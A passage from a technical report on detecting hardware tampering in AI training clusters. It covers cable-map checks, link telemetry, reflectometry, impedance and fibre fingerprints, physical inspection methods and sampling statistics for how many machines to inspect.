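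The comparison will mostly find honest mistakes, especially at first. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training an open language model, describes problems in two new clusters, from badly seated cables to servers listed in the wrong order. All such mistakes are worth fixing before training starts. *A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) describes scripts that can run while technicians are still plugging in cables, letting them correct each one immediately. Once the network matches its plan exactly, a later mismatch means that somebody has moved a cable, and the operator can look for a work order that explains it.

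The comparison is much harder if the software has no record of which physical switch corresponds to which position in the plan, because it then has to match two large diagrams by their shape alone. *A3* (2020) presents a method for doing this in fat trees, a common type of data-centre network. In experiments, the method found every fault when the number of bad links was below a limit that depends on the size of the network, while an earlier method was at most 12% accurate. An operator can avoid the problem by recording each switch's serial number and position during installation.

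A map is also only as reliable as the devices' reports. *CrossCheck* (2026) describes a way to check these reports on networks that connect distant sites. It decides whether a link is up by majority vote among five signals: two from the router at each end and one from traffic counts across the network. The signals conflicted in only 0.02% of cases, and the vote resolved all of them. The system is meant to catch faulty data, but the same approach should also help against sabotage, because an insider who controlled one router could directly falsify only two of the five signals.

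### Links that don't appear on the map

Discovery finds a link only if the devices at its ends identify themselves. NVIDIA's *Known Issues in This Release* says the Cable Validation Tool doesn't support unmanaged switches, which lack management software. An optical splitter has no electronics, and the devices on either side of it still detect each other, so the map doesn't change. A cable between two machines that the operator doesn't know about won't appear on the map either.

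A silent device plugged into a managed switch is easier to find because the port becomes active with no known neighbour. An active port with no known neighbour can also have an innocent cause, such as a server with the discovery protocol turned off. The operator can make this alert more useful by disabling spare ports and making sure every legitimate device identifies itself.

Software also can't detect patch panels, where technicians join one length of cable to another, because the panels are passive. It detects only the active devices at the two ends. NVIDIA's plan format has an optional sheet for recording each length of cable in order, with its part number and the rack and port where it ends, but someone still has to walk the route to check that the sheet is correct. A search for unrecorded links has to account for every cable and powered object in the rack, including those that no software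 has reported.

Inspectors can search for a radio transmitter with a radio survey, in which a receiver steps through a range of frequencies and measures the power at each one. In open space the signal weakens with the square of the distance, so it is 100 times stronger at 1 metre than at 10 metres, and an inspector can find the source by moving towards the stronger signal. In a data centre, however, metal racks reflect and block radio waves, and thousands of servers produce radio noise. Comparing each reading with an earlier one from the same spot therefore works better than comparing it with a general limit.

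A survey can't detect a transmitter that is off at the time, which was one of the NSA's difficulties with the Soviet typewriter bugs. Receivers permanently installed in the hall have a better chance, especially against theft of a model. Sending a terabyte at 10 megabits per second takes more than nine days of continuous transmission, which would give the receivers plenty of time to detect the signal. A device that sends only a few short messages would be much harder to detect.

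### Error rates and signal margin

Link telemetry, the stream of measurements that network devices take of their own connections, shows how well each link is working. One of these measurements is the bit error rate, the fraction of bits the receiver misreads. Engineers measure it before error correction (the raw rate) and after (the effective rate).

NVIDIA's tool accepts a raw error rate of up to one in a million. At 400 gigabits per second, that allows 400,000 wrong bits every second, nearly all of which the receiver corrects. High raw error rates are normal on modern links because each pulse carries two bits by using one of four levels, which are closer together than the two levels used on older links. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) likewise gives one in a million as the usual limit for four-level signals and one in a trillion for two-level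 ones.

After correction, NVIDIA allows no errors at all in a link's first 125 minutes. This sounds arbitrary, but there is a likely reason for it. A 400-gigabit link carries 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits in that time. If the true effective error rate were *b*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* bits would be

(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*nb*</sup>

A link with an error rate of one in 10<sup>15</sup> has a probability of *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%, of passing the test. A link that passes therefore probably has an error rate below one in 10<sup>15</sup>, which is also NVIDIA's limit for measurements of six hours or longer.

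The raw error rate, measured before correction, is more useful for detecting tampering because error correction hides damage until it suddenly fails. A code widely used on 400-gigabit Ethernet sends data in blocks of 544 ten-bit symbols and can repair up to 15 wrong symbols per block. If errors are independent, a raw rate of one wrong bit in 10,000 produces an unrepairable block about once in 300 years, while a rate of one in 1,000 produces about 12,000 every second. A link can therefore get much worse without affecting training, but the change will be clear in the raw rate.

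The raw rate is sensitive because it depends on the signal margin, the distance between a signal level and the point where the receiver would mistake it for another level. For a simple two-level signal, let *Q* be that distance divided by the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation). If the noise follows a normal distribution, the error rate is

*b* = ½ erfc(*Q* / √2)

where erfc is a standard function for the area in the tail of the distribution. At *Q* = 7, about 1.3 bits in a trillion are wrong. At *Q* = 6, the figure is about one in a billion, nearly 800 times as many. So a loss of one-seventh of the margin, whatever its cause, can make a very visible difference to the error count.

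On optical links, the operator can also compare the power of the light that leaves one end with the power that reaches the other. Engineers express the loss in decibels:

loss = 10 log<sub>10</sub>(power sent / power received)

The tool raises an alert when the difference is more than 3 decibels, a loss of about half the light. That limit is suitable for finding faults, but to find tampering, it makes more sense to compare each link with its own history and investigate any lasting drop. Dirt on a connector can also cause a drop, in which case cleaning it should bring the light back.

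NVIDIA's *Prometheus Metrics Endpoint* lists the other readings the tool can supply, including the power in each of up to eight lanes of light, the transceiver's temperature, and the cable's serial number. The tool also counts how often someone has removed and reinserted a transceiver or swapped it for another. This is useful for security because the operator can compare each swap with a work order. The service that supplies the readings doesn't require a password, though. NVIDIA warns that the readings reveal the network's layout and recommends restricting which machines can reach the service.

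Poor readings are common even without tampering. Dust drifting through the light path of a plug-in transceiver can briefly interrupt a link. According to Alibaba figures cited in *SHIFT* (2025), optical parts caused 6.7% of all training failures and network cards caused 9.1%. Microsoft's Azure put the network's share at 8.3% in its InfiniBand clusters.

Checking neighbouring links helps to separate the causes. *Loom* (2026) attributes a problem to a switch's surroundings when more than half of the switch's active ports, and at least three, have high error rates or too many repeated packets. Heat, dust or poor airflow could affect that many ports at once, but separate cable faults are unlikely to. Deliberately blocking the cooling would produce the same result, so the operator would have to check why the switch was hot.

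Matching a fault to a visit also requires checking how closely the timestamps from different devices agree. When Araujo and colleagues examined a transceiver that repeatedly dropped its links, the network cards and switches had recorded slightly different times for the same interruptions. This difference wouldn't matter when comparing a fault with a two-hour shift, but it could reverse the apparent order of two events a moment apart.

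### Echoes in copper

Telemetry can show that a link has changed, but usually not where. Time-domain reflectometry can locate the change by sending a pulse or a sudden voltage step down the cable and timing the echoes. An echo comes from any point where the cable's impedance changes, such as a connector, a crushed section or an added wire.

The size of the echo follows from two facts about that point: the voltage must be the same on both sides of it, and so must the current. Let the cable's normal impedance be *Z*<sub>0</sub> and the impedance beyond the point be *Z*. A fraction *r* of the incoming voltage is reflected and a fraction *t* continues. Since the current equals the voltage divided by the impedance, and the reflected current flows backwards,

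1 + *r* = *t*

(1 − *r*) / *Z*<sub>0</sub> = *t* / *Z*

Putting the first equation into the second and rearranging gives

*r* = (*Z* − *Z*<sub>0</sub>) / (*Z* + *Z*<sub>0</sub>)

High-speed copper links use pairs of wires, commonly with an impedance of 100 ohms. If the impedance falls to 90 ohms at some point, *r* is −10/190, or about −5.3%, and the minus sign means the echo is upside down. A broken wire has almost infinite impedance and reflects the whole pulse upright, while a short circuit reflects all of it upside down. If the impedance doesn't change, there is no echo. Keysight's *TDR/TDT Concepts* explains this for a cable with a matching load at its end.

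The delay gives the position. The pulse travels to the change and back, so if it moves at speed *v* and the echo returns after time *T*, the distance is

*d* = *vT* / 2

In a cable where signals travel at 0.7 times the speed of light, an echo after 10 nanoseconds comes from about 1.05 metres away. IEEE's *Time Domain Reflectometry (tdr)* uses the same delay with a cable speed of 0.66 times the speed of light, which gives a distance of about 0.99 metres. The operator therefore needs the right speed for each type of cable, because confusing these two would shift the apparent fault by about 6 centimetres per metre.

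If the impedance returns to 100 ohms further along, a second echo follows, this time upright. The time between the two echoes gives the length of the altered section. An instrument can separate the echoes only if its pulse is short enough. With a step that rises in 50 trillionths of a second, it can distinguish changes about half a centimetre apart in the faster cable.

Some additions produce weak echoes. *CAN Radar* (2019), a paper on finding extra devices on a car's internal network, explains that a high-impedance device changes the total impedance only slightly when it is connected in parallel with a low-impedance one. The cable may also weaken the echo so much that the instrument misses it. Comparing a new trace with an older one of the same cable therefore gives the clearest results.

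Electronics inside the cable cause a more basic problem. A chip that boosts the signal receives it on one side and sends a new one from the other, so the test pulse stops at the chip and the instrument measures only the stretch before it. NVIDIA says the cables in its rack cartridges are active, while LightCounting says they are passive. If they are active, an operator can't test their whole length from one end.

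An ordinary reflectometer also requires a technician to unplug the cable, which takes the link out of service. Some instruments work on live wires by sending a spread-out, noise-like signal that they can distinguish from normal traffic. They can locate faults in aircraft wiring to within a few centimetres, but that wiring carries far slower signals than the cables in an AI cluster.

### Echoes in glass

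Optical reflectometry uses light. At a boundary between two materials, the fraction of the light's power that comes back is

*R* = ((*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub>) / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>))²

where *n* is the refractive index, the factor by which the material slows light. The square appears because this formula is for power, while the one for copper was for voltage. At a gap where glass (1.47) meets air (1), about 3.6% of the light returns. Light travels through the fibre at *c*/*n*, where *c* is its speed in a vacuum, so the distance to the reflection is

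*d* = *cT* / (2*n*)

An echo after 10 nanoseconds comes from about 1.02 metres away.

Glass also scatters a little light back from every point along the fibre. This Rayleigh backscatter comes from microscopic irregularities left by manufacturing. A trace of the returning light slopes gently downwards as the fibre absorbs and scatters the pulse. A connector adds a spike, while a tight bend or a splitter causes a sudden drop. Single-mode fibre, a common type, loses only about 0.02 decibels in 50 metres, so the fibre's normal loss cannot account for a noticeable drop partway along a data-hall cable.

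As with copper, shorter pulses show finer detail. A 10-nanosecond pulse is about two metres long in the fibre and cannot distinguish points less than a metre apart. That resolution is too coarse for many cables in a data hall. *Remote Sensing with High Spatial Resolution* (2024) reached 2 centimetres by sending long coded sequences of very short pulses. Another method sweeps the light through a range of frequencies. *Coherent transceiver architecture enabling data transmission and optical identification* (2024) gives its resolution as *v*/(2Δ*F*), where *v* is the speed of light in the fibre and Δ*F* is the width of the sweep. A sweep of 100 gigahertz can distinguish points about a millimetre apart.

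Distance is a bigger problem for companies that train one model across several sites. *High-Spatial-Resolution Optical Correlation-Domain Reflectometry with 100-km Measurement Range* (2025) reports locating connection points along about 100 kilometres of fibre to within 19 centimetres in 20 seconds. The method could also separate two reflections 25 centimetres apart at the far end. That is accurate enough to send an inspector to a particular cabinet or manhole.

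These instruments can detect disturbance as well as damage, because stretching or warming the fibre changes the backscatter. *Remote Sensing with High Spatial Resolution* describes a test that detected a 120-hertz sound, played to a 4-metre section of fibre, from 216 metres away. In principle, an operator could use this effect to notice someone handling a cable, and alarmed conduits can use it too. Fans and pumps in a data hall would also shake the fibres, so the alarm would have to distinguish handling from their normal vibration.

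### Impedance fingerprints

No wire is perfectly uniform. Small variations in its width and materials produce a pattern of faint echoes that differs for every cable and every trace (a flat wire on a circuit board). The operator can record this pattern while the equipment is trusted and use it later as a fingerprint. A replacement of the same model will have a different pattern, even if its label and serial number are perfect copies.

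*A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture* (Xu, Mauldin and colleagues, presented at the ISCA computer architecture conference in 2020) describes a small circuit that reads these fingerprints while a connection is in use. The circuit uses the ordinary data signals as its pulses, so it doesn't interrupt them.

The echoes can be weaker than the electrical noise, so the circuit measures each point on the echo many times and records only whether the voltage is above a reference level. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 millivolt and the reading is above the reference 69% of the time, the true voltage is about half a millivolt above it. The method depends on noise, because without it every reading of a point would be the same and wouldn't show how far the voltage is from the reference.

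Xu and colleagues tested the circuit on six board traces, each 25 centimetres long, taking 8,192 measurements. They compared two patterns by multiplying them point by point and adding up the results, which gives a high score when the patterns match. They reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches are as common as false alarms.

| Condition | Equal error rate |
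|---|---|
| Room temperature | Under 0.06% |
| A high-speed circuit nearby | 0.06% |
| Temperature varying from 23 °C to 75 °C | 0.14% |
| Vibration at 1 to 50 hertz | 0.27% |

They also tried three kinds of tampering. They replaced the chip at the end of a trace with another of the same model, soldered on a wire, and held a magnetic probe near the trace without touching it. All three produced clear changes, which the circuit could also locate. The soldered wire left a permanent mark in the pattern even after they removed it, so a later check could still reveal the tampering. They reported measurements from before and after each change but gave no detection rates.

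These results are good for a prototype, but they come from only six traces on one custom board, and the test connection ran at 156 megahertz, hundreds of times slower than the links between accelerators. Even a low error rate would cause frequent false alarms. Each check takes up to 50 microseconds, so a wire could be checked 20,000 times a second, and a false alarm rate of 0.06% would then produce 12 false alarms per second on every wire. The operator could require several mismatches in a row, but heat and vibration last much longer than a few checks and could cause a whole series of mismatches. Xu and colleagues expect that monitoring several wires together would reduce the errors sharply, but they hadn't tested this.

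Such a circuit has to be part of the chips at the ends of the connection, so chip makers would have to include it. An operator can't add it to accelerators it has already bought.

A related method examines the signal a device sends, so it needs no echoes. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (Wool and Gilboa Markevich, 2020) considers a technician who replaces a transmitter on an aircraft's data network with a rogue device. The network cannot check who sent a message, but different hardware produces a slightly different electrical signal, so a monitor can detect the swap even while the rogue device sends normal data. The same idea might reveal a substituted cable or transceiver in a cluster, but the paper studied a much simpler and slower network.

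### Measuring a whole board

Fingerprinting every trace on a server's circuit board would take a lot of circuitry. Researchers have therefore studied the power delivery network, the wiring and components that supply power to all the chips. Anything connected to this network changes its impedance a little, so a single measurement can cover many parts of the board.

The instrument sends in signals over a range of frequencies and measures how much comes back at each. Rearranging the reflection formula gives the impedance:

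*Z* = *Z*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)

*Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) explains that each component affects a particular range of frequencies, so an added or missing part changes the corresponding part of the curve. *ChipletQuake* (2025) adds that parts outside the chip dominate at low frequencies, while structures on the chip and the layer beneath it dominate at very high ones. Changing a chip's logic or wiring can alter its capacitance (its ability to store charge) and so shift the high-frequency end of the curve. *ChipletQuake* uses a sensor on the chip to look for such changes.

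This could help an operator screen servers when they arrive or come back from repair. But components vary, so even two healthy boards won't have identical curves, and an alteration will stand out only if it changes the curve by more than that normal variation. An inspector also can't tell from the curve what somebody added, and would still have to look at the board or X-ray it.

### Backscatter fingerprints

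The irregularities in optical fibre can serve as a fingerprint too. *Optical identification using physical unclonable functions* (Nadimi Goki, Civelli and colleagues, 2023) proposes storing the backscatter pattern of every fibre in a network and checking it periodically. A "physical unclonable function" is an object with random features that nobody can practically reproduce. Replacing a fibre or inserting a splitter would change the backscatter pattern.

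One test simulated half a metre of fibre and turned its pattern into a 64 × 64 grid of ones and zeros (4,096 bits). Grids from a hundred noisy readings of the same fibre differed by 144 bits on average, while grids from different fibres differed by 1,994, or about half the bits. With a threshold between these figures, the calculated chance of a wrong identification was around 10<sup>−60</sup>.

That number shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that noise affects each bit independently, and real failures are more likely to come from something the simulation left out, such as a mislabelled record or a damaged connector. Another test used 200 stored identities, each made by combining patterns from two fibres, and 25 randomly generated fakes. All 200 genuine identities matched and none of the fakes did. But a method that accepts 11% of fakes would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting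 all 25.

This method suits data centres because their links are short and usually don't need amplifiers. The amplifiers in long-distance networks contain one-way components called isolators, which stop the backscatter from returning. Without isolators in the way, an instrument may be able to check several joined fibres from one end. Nadimi Goki and colleagues suggest using the method to identify switch ports in colocation buildings, but say that fingerprints of joined fibres need more study.

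Most of today's transceivers can't take these readings. *Coherent transceiver architecture enabling data transmission and optical identification* proposes one that can switch between sending data and identifying the fibre at the other end. The design relies on coherent optics, which compare incoming light with a reference laser and are more complex than the transceivers common on short links. Until such hardware is widespread, an operator would need separate instruments.

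### Temperature and reseated connectors

Sources disagree about how much temperature affects a fibre's fingerprint. Nadimi Goki and colleagues describe the backscatter pattern as robust against changes in temperature and strain. But *Fundamentals of Optical Fiber Sensing Schemes Based on Coherent Optical Time Domain Reflectometry* (2026) describes using the same kind of pattern to measure how fast temperature changes, with an uncertainty of about 0.05 °C per second. The likely explanation is that heat does change the pattern, but in a predictable way that software can correct for. The operator would still have to test this in a working hall, where a cable may run from a cool aisle into hot exhaust air.

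Temperature changes seem to interfere less with measurements of copper. Heat changes the impedance along the whole trace in roughly the same way, so the pattern of differences mostly remains. This fits the results of Xu and colleagues, in which the error rate more than doubled over a 52 °C range but stayed below 0.2%.

Ordinary repairs also alter the readings. When a technician unplugs a cable and plugs it back in, the contacts meet slightly differently and the echo at the connector changes. The reading from the middle of the cable should stay the same. It therefore makes sense to compare the ends and the middle separately, and to take a new reading of the ends after each authorised repair. Someone other than the repair technician should approve the new reading. Otherwise, an insider could alter a cable and record the altered version as normal.

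### Cost across a cluster

Comparing the network with its plan requires very little extra hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Cable Validations*, one server with 16 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory is enough for a network of 5,000 to 10,000 devices. Link telemetry requires almost as little because the transceivers and switches already take the measurements.

Testing cables by hand takes far more labour. If a technician needs five minutes to unplug a cable, measure it and plug it back in, testing all 15,415 cables in NVIDIA's example cluster of 4,608 GPUs would take about 1,285 hours, or 32 working weeks for one person. A site with 300,000 cables would need 25,000 hours. Unplugging that many cables would also let in dust, wear out connectors and disturb neighbouring links, which might well cause more faults than a saboteur would.

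Reflectometry is therefore best for new cables before installation and for links that already look suspicious. Routine checks of connections and signal quality can run continuously on every link to identify those that need a closer look. These checks would miss a cable altered without affecting either, so it is also worth testing some links at random.

### Finding a baseline to trust

Nearly all these methods compare a measurement with an earlier one. A fingerprint can show that a cable is the same one as last month, but not that it was sound to begin with.

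The operator can compare cables of the same model with each other. Each cable has a different fingerprint, but their average impedance, length and signal loss should be similar, so one altered cable in a thousand should stand out. This doesn't work if a supplier altered the whole batch. Buying from two suppliers makes a shared alteration less likely, though their cables may also differ for legitimate reasons.

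The operator can also calculate what measurements a sound unit should produce. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) does this for circuit boards by using the design files to estimate the impedance of the power delivery network. The operator can then compare a new board with the estimate without needing a trusted board. The estimate has to be accurate enough that normal manufacturing differences don't look like tampering, and the design files have to be genuine. Manufacturers may be reluctant to share the detailed files for their newest servers. Without those files, the operator can take a few units apart, check them thoroughly, and use measurements of the sound ones as the reference for the rest.

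## What can physical inspection find, and how much must be inspected?

An electrical measurement can show that a circuit board has changed, but someone has to look at the board to find out how. Inspections range from walking past the racks to removing a chip's layers one at a time under a microscope. More thorough inspections find more, but they keep equipment out of service for longer, and the most thorough ones destroy it. An operator therefore has to decide how many machines to inspect and how thoroughly.

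MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a similar range of inspections. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, was studying how inspectors could check that a data centre's owner was keeping to an international agreement. A company looking for insider tampering can use the same methods, although it may have to inspect many more machines.

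### Visual checks

In the simplest inspection, someone walks along the racks with the cabling plan and looks for cables, modules and boxes that aren't on it. This requires no downtime, and MIRI expects that inspectors could check most of a data centre's pods this way. The inspection can find passive objects, such as patch panels and optical splitters, that send no identifying information over the network, but it can't find anything inside a closed case.

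Inspectors also miss things that are in plain view. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has looked at research on medical images because reading them resembles reading ultrasonic scans of equipment. It cites a 1959 study in which experienced radiologists missed 30% of the signs of disease on chest X-rays and saw disease in 2% of the healthy ones. Fatigue, distraction, inexperience and bias all affect accuracy. The study is old and comes from medicine, so its error rates are only a rough guide to how well a technician would spot an extra cable.

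Organisations often don't know how reliable their own inspectors are. According to See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, nobody had studied how reliably people inspect precision parts for nuclear weapons until Sandia National Laboratories tested them. An AI company could measure its inspectors' hit rate as it would an alarm's, by planting harmless objects in some racks.

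### Comparison with a known-good reference

An inspector will spot a change more easily with an unaltered unit, or pictures of one, to compare against. Engineers often call this reference a golden sample. *FPIC* (2022), a paper on checking circuit boards with cameras, describes the usual method, in which software lines up a photograph of the board with one of the reference, picks out features in both, and flags the differences. It cites a case in which researchers used this method to find modifications to boards that control fuel pumps.

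In *PCB-MC*, Villa, Gibson and Talavera (2026) show how much harder the task is without a reference. They took 615 photographs of boards with 197 different designs and marked 9,435 places where a component was missing. They then trained image-recognition software on some of the designs and tested it on the others.

| Method | Share of missing components it overlooked |
|---|---|
| Eight versions of standard object-detection software | 87% to 93% |
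| A two-stage method that proposes suspicious spots and then classifies them | 75% |
| Four programs that learn what normal boards look like and flag anything unusual | 100% |

False alarms were also a problem. The two-stage method's average scores, taken at face value, imply that only about one in eleven of its alarms was correct. Examining the photographs in smaller sections didn't help, so sharper cameras alone probably wouldn't either. Villa and colleagues blame the complete failure of the last four programs on the lack of an aligned reference for each design.

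A saboteur is more likely to add a component than to remove one. The object-detection software did better at finding components that were present, but still missed 51% to 67% of them. It would probably do better in a training cluster, where thousands of boards share one design and the operator can photograph them all from the same angle. The results still suggest that an operator should put more effort into getting a good reference than into choosing the software.

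Photographs also show only the surface. According to *PDNPulse* (2022), a paper on detecting altered boards electrically, surface images can't reveal sophisticated counterfeits.

### Where a trusted reference comes from

As with cables, the operator can start by comparing several units from separate deliveries. If 1% of units are altered, there is a 97% chance that three randomly chosen units are all unaltered.

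Buying a few units through a reseller that doesn't know who the final customer is would help against an attacker who intercepts one company's shipments, as the NSA did with network equipment. If the factory altered every unit it sold in the same way, the operator would have to rely on the manufacturer's design files or a careful teardown instead.

Two untampered boards with the same model number may look different, because manufacturers sometimes switch to an equivalent component mid-production. The operator needs a reference for each version, along with the manufacturer's list of approved changes. Without these, inspectors will get used to dismissing differences.

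An insider could also defeat the comparison by swapping the reference or its stored pictures, so it makes sense to keep both away from the people who repair the machines and to give a second team its own copy of the pictures.

### Weighing and electrical tests

Weighing a part is quick, and it can reveal an added component if the extra mass is large compared with the normal variation between healthy parts. If healthy servers differed by 20 grams because of small variations in their cables, screws and cooling parts, an extra gram would go unnoticed, however precise the scale. The same gram would be obvious in a transceiver if healthy transceivers differed by only a tenth of a gram. Weighing is therefore more promising for small parts than for whole servers, and inspectors can do it before installation.

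A flying-probe test is an electrical test in which a machine moves needles around a circuit board to check whether the right points are connected. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026) describes this as a routine test after manufacture, which can be repeated once the components are in place. To test a board from a working cluster, an inspector would first have to remove it from the server.

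An altered board can still pass this test. The same survey describes attacks that make a board's wiring age faster, which can eventually break a circuit. The connections would all be correct when the board was new, so a single test on delivery isn't enough.

Impedance measurements cover more of the board at once. But *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* cautions that external electrical methods are usually worse than imaging at locating a change, and may need larger samples to limit false alarms.

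### X-ray and CT imaging

An X-ray picture is a shadow of everything between the source and the detector. If the beam starts with intensity *I*<sub>0</sub> and passes through layers of thickness *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the intensity that reaches the detector is

*I* = *I*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−(*μ*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *μ*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …)</sup>

where each *μ* measures how strongly that layer's material absorbs X-rays. Metal absorbs much more than plastic, so chips, wires and solder stand out inside a plastic connector.

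Dense equipment is harder to inspect by X-ray. Suppose 10,000 X-ray photons would reach one point of the detector and an added component blocks 10% of them. The random variation in the count is about √10,000 = 100, so a drop of 1,000 is unmistakable. If the surrounding metal blocks 99% of the beam, only 100 photons arrive and the random variation is about 10. The component now blocks about 10 photons, which is no larger than the random variation. Making the component as clear as before would take an exposure 100 times as long.

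Computed tomography (CT) shows components that would be hidden behind others in a single X-ray image. The scanner takes images from many angles, and a computer uses them to work out the three-dimensional structure. This takes longer than a single image.

Sources disagree about how well X-rays work on finished boards. *FPIC* says inspectors can't use them on assembled boards because the mounted components distort the image. *PDNPulse* says they can capture a board's full internal structure, but only at high cost and after someone has removed the components. Yet the NSA found the Soviet bugs by X-raying whole typewriters. The answer probably depends on what the inspector is looking for. Tracing every fine wire inside a board may well require a bare board, but finding an extra component may only require comparing the X-ray with one of an untampered unit, where the original components cast the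 same shadows. A server is much more crowded than a typewriter, though, so the NSA's success doesn't guarantee that X-rays would reveal an added component there.

MIRI notes that comparing a component's insides with a known-good reference is already standard practice for finding counterfeit electronics. Thiergart and colleagues propose that AI developers use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. The first inspection of cables and transceivers can be done in the warehouse without any downtime, but an installed server has to be removed from its rack.

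### Opening servers and destroying parts

An inspector who removes the cover can find devices on the memory bus, extra circuit boards and other objects that don't belong. MIRI gives the example of a hard drive the owner hasn't declared. This kind of inspection would miss tampering inside a normal-looking component.

The computing time lost to an inspection depends on how much of the cluster has to stop. Opening one tray of a GB200 rack takes four GPUs out of service. If that lasts two hours and spare machines take over the work, the operator loses eight GPU-hours. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) assumes, for a rough estimate, that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day, or 2,400 chip-hours. The loss could be closer to that figure for an inspection during a synchronous run without spares.

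Opening a server also gives the inspector a chance to tamper with it, so the operator has to trust its inspectors at least as much as its technicians. Choosing inspectors from a separate team would make it harder for one insider to both alter a machine and approve it.

The most thorough method is to take a chip apart and photograph its circuitry. *EVHA* (2022) describes software that compares electron-microscope pictures of a chip with its intended layout. The software counts the small blocks of circuitry in each row and raises a warning if the number is wrong. It then lays the picture over the layout and compares the shape of each block with its counterpart. This could reveal a hardware Trojan that no external test would trigger. But it requires the chip's layout, which a company that buys its accelerators doesn't normally have.

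Imaging a chip can also be slow. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) put the time to record one chip with a conventional laser microscope at several hours to tens of days. At ten days per chip, imaging 300 chips with one microscope would take about eight years. Instruments have improved since then, but accelerators have also become larger and their circuitry finer.

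MIRI's author is unsure whether destructive teardowns would favour the inspector or a state that had hidden something well, but suspects they would deter many attempts. An inspector who takes a part away has practically unlimited time to examine it, and the attacker can't know what the inspector will miss. The operator can also choose which parts to sacrifice. Some possible hiding places, such as cables and transceivers, cost much less to replace than an accelerator.

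### How many machines to inspect

Suppose that a share *p* of the machines is altered, and that an inspection of an altered machine spots the alteration with probability *q*. A randomly chosen machine is altered with probability *p*, so one inspection finds an alteration with probability *pq* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *pq*. If the inspections are independent, the chance that *n* of them all find nothing is (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one alteration is therefore

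1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>

MIRI gives the same formula for perfect inspections, where *q* = 1. To reach a confidence *C*, the operator needs

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *pq*)

If 1% of the machines are altered and inspections are perfect, it takes 299 inspections to have 95% confidence of finding at least one altered machine. If inspections detect only half of the alterations, it takes 598. The number needed for 95% confidence is about 3/(*pq*), where *p* is the fraction of machines altered and *q* is the fraction of alterations that inspections detect, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *pq*) is about −*pq* when *pq* is small. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, so a sample of 299 gives the same confidence for 100,000 machines as for 10,000.

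False alarms add to the work. With the radiologists' error rates, *q* would be 0.7 and the operator would need 427 inspections, which on average would find three altered machines and raise eight or nine false alarms. The operator should therefore start with a quick check and follow it with a more thorough one on any machine it flags. If the second check confirms 90% of the altered machines flagged by the first, the overall *q* falls to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

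An average value of *q* can also be misleading. Imagine an inspection that always finds extra circuit boards but never finds altered chips. If the two were equally common, *q* would average 0.5, but no number of these inspections would find an altered chip. For each kind of tampering, the operator should work out a separate *q* and use at least one method that can detect it.

The downtime is manageable if inspectors can work on one machine at a time. In a cluster of 10,000 trays with four GPUs each, opening 299 trays for two hours apiece loses as much computing time as stopping the whole cluster for under four minutes. If each inspection instead took 100 chips out of use for a day, as Baker assumes, the loss would equal a full shutdown of about 18 hours.

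### When only one machine is altered

Finding nothing in 299 perfect inspections is good evidence that less than 1% of the machines are altered. In a cluster of 10,000 machines, dozens could still be altered, and a saboteur may need only one because a single slow accelerator delays all the others.

If exactly one of *N* machines is altered, inspecting *n* of them, chosen at random, has a *qn*/*N* chance of finding it, where *q* is the chance that inspecting the altered machine reveals the alteration. If *q* is 1, inspecting 299 of 10,000 machines gives about a 3% chance, and reaching 95% would take 9,500 inspections. If *q* is 0.5, inspecting every machine once would give only a 50% chance.

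| Altered machines out of 10,000 | Chance that 299 inspections find one, *q* = 1 | Chance when *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In the Supermicro case, an outside firm tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Depending on the size of the sample, such a test can show that widespread tampering is unlikely, but it can't rule out a handful of altered boards.

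Proposals for AI treaties rely on random sampling because a violator needs many chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers how inspectors could detect a secret training run from records stored on the chips. An inspector would check a chip's serial number, read its records, and look for signs that someone had tampered with the recording mechanism. Examining any one chip used in the run would expose it.

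Shavit calculates how many of 100,000 chips inspectors would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run. A run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would need only 10 NVIDIA H100 chips for a year, so inspectors would have to examine 24,300 chips to have that chance of catching it. A much larger projected run would need about 4,030 chips, so examining 60 would be enough. To have a 90% chance of finding a single altered chip, inspectors would have to examine 90,000.

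When *M* of *N* chips are involved in a violation, *p* is *M*/*N*, and a 90% chance of detection requires inspecting a fraction of about 2.3/*M* of all the chips. Baker estimates from this that if a violation required 10,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine only 0.023% of the total. He notes that random sampling works when a violation involves many items and the number of innocent ones isn't vastly larger. Sabotage of a single machine doesn't meet these conditions, so random sampling is poorly suited to finding it.

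The consequences of discovery also differ. Shavit and MIRI both assume a violator that will cheat only if it can avoid being caught, so one discovery defeats it. A state that recruits a technician may be able to deny any connection, and tampering with a single machine can pass for an ordinary fault. A 3% chance of discovery might worry the technician much more than it worries the state.

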